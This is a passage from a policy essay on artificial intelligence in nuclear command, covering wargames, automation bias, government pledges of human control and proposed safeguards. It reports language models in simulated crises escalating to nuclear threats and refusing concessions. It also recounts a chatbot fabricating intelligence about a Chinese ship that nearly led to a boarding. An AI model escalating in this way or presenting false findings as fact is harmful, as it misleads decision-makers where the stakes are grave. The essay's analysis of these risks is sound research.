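The last column bears on Klare's remark that a machine "may tend to assume the worst". Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression, but GPT-5.2 underestimated it and Claude was close to neutral. The games therefore don't support a general rule about how machines judge their opponents. A government that bought one of these models as an adviser would get that model's particular bias, and might not know its direction.

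GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its typical peak was 175 points, about the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against another model. With one, its typical peak was 900, above a strategic nuclear threat, and it won three-quarters of its games. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with. Still, a president would most want advice when time was short, and a model that had seemed restrained in tests without deadlines might then recommend something very different.

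The models also made mistakes similar to those people make in crises. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted an earlier unfulfilled threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike but predicted only a threat, and the opponent struck.

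Some of the results resemble Klare's flash war. After a nuclear-level move, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. But the outcome depended heavily on which models played each other. Claude against Claude went nuclear by the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 against itself played all forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Because the games were turn-based, they cannot show whether escalation would happen too fast for humans to intervene.

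The 95% figure is not a forecast. Payne ran only 21 games and had no human players for comparison. Some prompts described leaders as inclined to take risks or told them that an opportunity might not come again, and each game had a winner and a loser. The models played leaders, whereas Klare was worried about software that advises them. Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. The finding most likely to last is that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of its restraint in another.

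Games like these may be more useful for research than for command. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the conservative Heritage Foundation wants the War Department to use language models to understand how crises escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Payne also sees simulation as a promising research tool, provided researchers first check where the models reason like people and where they don't.

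### Trusting the computer too much, or too little

The evidence on automation bias is less direct, because nobody can test a president in a real nuclear alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, comes closer to such a test than most studies. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. These results support Klare's fear, but they also suggest that training might reduce the bias, although a short briefing could make it worse. The participants were members of the public, and their task was far simpler than judging a nuclear attack.

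Lin uses a false alarm to show what overreliance could do. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed an attack. A good training tape imitates everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. Someone had to look beyond the data to see the mistake. His conclusion assumes that the AI would receive its data through the contaminated computer. If it had its own connection to the radars and satellites, it could have detected that they were reporting no attack. The incident is a strong argument for giving both software and officers separate access to the raw readings.

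Distrust can also do harm. SIPRI pointed out that operators who doubt an AI system may ignore intelligence it has combined correctly. The aim should be for people to trust a system about as much as its reliability warrants, which is difficult when they cannot see how it reached its answer and have no real attacks to check it against.

The problem extends to information from outside the command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025), a non-profit security organisation, interviewed 32 experts after its science advisers raised the concern that a human in the loop might be necessary but insufficient. The advisers feared that AI and other new technologies could make the information that reaches that human unreliable. Even a president who distrusted the computer entirely could then be misled by a forged video or a false report.

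### The case for selective use

Lin complains mainly that most of the debate concerns the dangers, when AI could be used anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that a computer can. He says that no serious proposal would let a computer make the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin's article is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the president's advance instructions count as the decision. But Lin is right that most proposed uses are much less dramatic.

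He offers six signs that a use is relatively safe:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Civilian companies are doing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to check it against.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the worst damage.

Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on this list. Software that recommends a response to an attack in progress does badly, because the stakes are enormous, there is little time for review, and nobody can check a judgement about an enemy's intentions. Early warning falls between them. The list gives Congress the kind of standard that Klare's article lacked, but it sets no threshold for how many signs are enough, and Lin admits that they have no common scale.

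AI could even strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as criminal conduct, financial trouble or drug use. AI could flag cases for a person to review. It could also recognise people at secure doors by how they walk. Klare's warnings hardly apply to these uses.

Lin is more pessimistic than Klare about treaties. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could disguise that. He concludes that countries should rely on restraint in their own systems. The difficulty of verification is a serious problem for the binding limits on decision support that Klare proposed later in 2020. Acton's answer for cyberattacks is that the victim can detect a violation and retaliate. That would not work for decision-support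 software, because a rival's software leaves no trace in anyone else's network.

### Automation as a way of making threats

Klare attributed the appeal of automation to the need for speed and the flood of data. A leader might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out invites devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a better chance of winning. A computer programmed to launch could similarly make a nuclear threat more believable, because carrying it out would no longer depend on a leader's decision at the time.

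Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Putin keeps the decision to launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO action. The table shows what automation changed.

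| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
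| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the politicians. The politicians were still less willing to defy the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that automated threats were more credible but does not mention that the public and the politicians differed.

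*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes a vaguer warning in which Putin does not mention nuclear weapons. Members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after that warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one. Nearly all of the increase came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it. On a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin, the explicit threat added 0.39 points and automation another 0.18.

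The experiment also made the threat easier to believe, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on or that it had no hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest chance that the claim is true could increase the pressure.

Klare did not consider this motive, although Horowitz and his co-authors had raised it in 2019 in the paper he drew on. A leader using automation as a threat would give up control deliberately and publicly, rather than lose it gradually as Klare feared. Better testing would do little to discourage such a leader, who might benefit if the opponent feared an accident. The Soviet officials who discussed announcing a fully automatic Perimeter were considering a defensive version of the same idea.

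## Human control in government policy and military practice, 2022 to 2026

Governments began to adopt versions of Klare's principle about two years after his article. In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises them, along with Russia and China, as nuclear-weapon states. The three promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 SIPRI paper by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan.

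The word "informing" makes this promise broader than Klare's. Assessing an attack and drafting the options both inform the president's decision, so the three governments promised to keep people involved in work that Klare expected machines to take over. They also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. But "involvement" could mean a staff that writes its own assessment or one officer who clicks "accept", and the governments did not list the actions they considered critical.

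The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt the wording. It put the same language in a February 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but removed it before the declaration's international launch in November. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a longer SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), reports that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had worried that the sentence might legitimise a human decision to use them. Their concern was reasonable, because a rule about who may launch a nuclear weapon assumes that launching one can be permissible.

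The wording appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the REAIM summit on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including Pakistan and the original three. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

China made its own commitment two months later, in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. It is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the work that informs it. China's commitment may also be weakening. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI comparison, notes that a 2025 Chinese white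 paper on arms control returned to an older, vaguer phrase, human control of "relevant weapon systems".

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act of December 2024, the U.S. Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This presumably means that somebody has to act, so silence would not count as consent. Lowther and McGiffin's system would seem to violate this policy because it would direct the forces by itself, even though the president had chosen the responses beforehand.

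The statute's policy, however, applies only after the president has decided. Software could assess the attack and write the list of options without violating the policy. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described Biden and Xi as having agreed on the same policy, but their Lima statement is about who makes the decision, not who carries it out.

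Congress also gave itself little means of enforcing the policy, since Section 1638 has no penalty and no reporting requirement. The same year's act did require annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a review of how Congress uses these acts to govern AI. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further than the statute by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. The fiscal 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, but none of the five that Basumallik and colleagues highlight is specifically about nuclear command.

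The broadest American commitment is still a sentence in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Under it, the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A later administration can drop this policy without Congress's approval. Saalman points out that the Trump administration published no review of its own in 2025, which makes its position harder to judge.

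UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 deals with military AI in general. It encourages dialogue and compliance with international law but does not bind governments. Ahead of the NPT's 2026 review conference, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of countries without nuclear weapons, warned that design flaws, biased data or misuse of AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons.

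Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but it requires only that humans be "involved", which is weaker than "control".

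| Commitment | Parties and force | Content | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States; political | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | None |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | Over 60 countries, four of them nuclear-armed; political | Same wording | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | China and the United States; political | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
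| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States; domestic law | AI should not compromise human action in carrying out the president's decision | General congressional oversight |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | China and the United States; spoken | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions made with AI | None, and no agreed text |

### What the militaries are doing

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they let it analyse and interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the statement in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He also quoted the previous commander, who in October 2024 saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". This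 resembles the merging of networks that Klare inferred from General Hyten's interview.

Scharre and Depp, however, wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

Both accounts can be true, since Strategic Command could rely heavily on AI to read incoming data while the Pentagon gave little priority to AI built for nuclear command. This would not be very reassuring, because Klare was worried about the assessment of the enemy, which general-purpose intelligence analysis tools can influence even if nobody labels them nuclear. Strategic Command also helps select the targets in American nuclear plans, and its commander's statement leaves open whether it uses AI for that work.

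Saalman compared what is publicly known about China, India and the United States. American official sources are by far the most informative, Chinese ones come a distant second, and Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear uses at all. For information on actual equipment, she had to rely largely on technical journals, the media and industry reports.

Many of the American uses Saalman found are in maintenance, diagnostics, testing and the management of the warhead stockpile, where Klare's warnings have little relevance. In India, there are signs of AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles and in the management systems of future warships. China's uses include missile guidance, but also decision-making and situational awareness in radars and early-warning platforms, which are much closer to what Klare feared. The evidence on early warning is unsettled. Four months earlier, Su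 and colleagues, including Saalman, had written that nobody had yet directly linked AI to China's work in that area.

### The Chinese ship

An incident during the American war with Iran shows how a machine's mistake can get past several people. In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN that September, citing four anonymous sources.

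According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write this up in the military's usual report format, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work.

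Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

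The chatbot was an analyst's tool and not part of a nuclear command system. Even a violent boarding would have been many steps away from nuclear use. The remark about a war is one anonymous person's opinion. A human analyst working alone might have misread the manifest too.

The incident still bears on Klare's principle because people were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the chatbot, and the military prepared the boarding based on its answer, but no machine had authority to act. Going back to the original evidence was the safeguard that worked, as in the training-tape alarm of 1979. It also helped that intercepting a ship takes much longer than a missile flight. A president with under ten minutes to decide would have little chance to ask where a sentence in a briefing came from.

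The Pentagon already had principles requiring its AI to be traceable and reliable. But CNN reported that military organisations used different systems and safety procedures, and that there was no single standard for verifying AI output. The department's leaders were also pressing for speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

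### Necessary but insufficient

Kimball used nearly the same words about the human in the loop in a September 2026 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He wrote that the principle has no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms, and that nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions about how each would put it into practice. The dangers he lists closely follow Klare's: less time for judgement, menus of options written by algorithms, and leaders who trust the machine over themselves. Kimball's organisation published Klare's article, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

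Klare also overstates one example. He warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and says that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. The Indian strike hit Nur Khan air base, not the nuclear headquarters nearby.

In October 2025, Su and colleagues at SIPRI found broad agreement that humans should keep control, but no clear definition of which actions must remain under human control. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment and mean different things by it. One may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. They may also differ on which equipment is covered. In China, "NC3" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing forces.

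The United States requires "human control" in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. Saalman notes that this could cause problems for missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, since it is unclear which standard would apply.

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the relevant technologies had not been fully studied. Better software could remove this reason, as it could the one Shanahan gave in 2019, that the technology was immature.

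Clearer definitions would not prevent automation bias, which Su and colleagues worry may set in gradually as officers get used to a system. An inspector who checked whether a person had approved each step would not detect the bias.

### Turning the principle into safeguards

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. The summary of *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an Arms Control Association feature published that November, calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to begin with a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. He and the SIPRI researchers also suggest more specific measures.

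Governments could agree on functions that AI may not perform. Su and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that governments set red lines for both the type and the extent of AI in nuclear systems. Negotiators could start from some public material. India, for example, has explained that only its political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council provides advice, so negotiators could discuss what software may do for each body.

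It is hard to decide how much the list should cover. The false report about the Chinese ship came from outside nuclear command, but a similar report could reach a president during a crisis. A list limited to NC3 would miss such cases, while one that covered every source of intelligence would forbid much of what armed forces now do with AI, and they would reject it. Rivals would also struggle to check compliance, for the reasons Lin gave about inspecting software.

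A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would be a more modest step. SIPRI's October report suggests it partly because experts believe no such weapon is in operation yet, so no country would have to give one up. But Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban might also have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear warhead, or governments could evade it by calling their vehicles conventional. That would extend the ban to conventional programmes that militaries value.

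Kimball's second suggestion is technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. They resemble the tripwires that Klare discussed in 2023. Permissive action links, an older kind of barrier that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code, are practical because they block one well-defined act. A firebreak would have to recognise escalation, which may depend on context, and so might need some of the judgement that people doubt machines have. Military planners would also fear that an enemy could deliberately trigger it to stop them from retaliating. Because a firebreak blocks actions, it would not prevent bad advice.

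Fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail, could also cover advice. The United States conducted one in 2022, and SIPRI's researchers want any future review to consider failures of AI models and threats to information security. A country can conduct a review without trusting or consulting its rivals, but they would have to accept the results without verifying them because most of the findings would be secret.

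Reviews also tend to lag behind the technology. The fiscal 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, while companies release new models many times a year. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it annually. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, used for the most consequential work, might have fewer users. A tool for a small nuclear planning staff could easily fall below the threshold.

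Agreements about behaviour would be easier to check, because countries can see much of what their rivals' ships and aircraft do. SIPRI's October report uses the 1972 US-Soviet rules for preventing incidents at sea as a model. Similar rules could cover underwater drones that operate near submarines carrying nuclear missiles. These rules would reduce the number of crises, but they would not change the software a president relies on during a crisis.

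In the last proposal, Kimball urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A president who did not expect to launch before the first warhead landed would have time to question a summary and look at the raw data. Of these measures, this one does the most to address the short deadlines that make automation attractive.

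Giving up launch on warning would also be the hardest change for governments. Su and colleagues find that countries with plans to launch on warning seem to be growing more committed to them. American officials believe that China may be moving towards such plans, and a retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Better AI for tracking submarines and mobile launchers would make waiting look even riskier. A promise to wait would also be hard to verify, because a country could keep the ability to launch quickly and continue to practise doing so. The SIPRI researchers nevertheless see a possible opening for talks, since every country that plans to launch on warning risks doing so because of an AI error.
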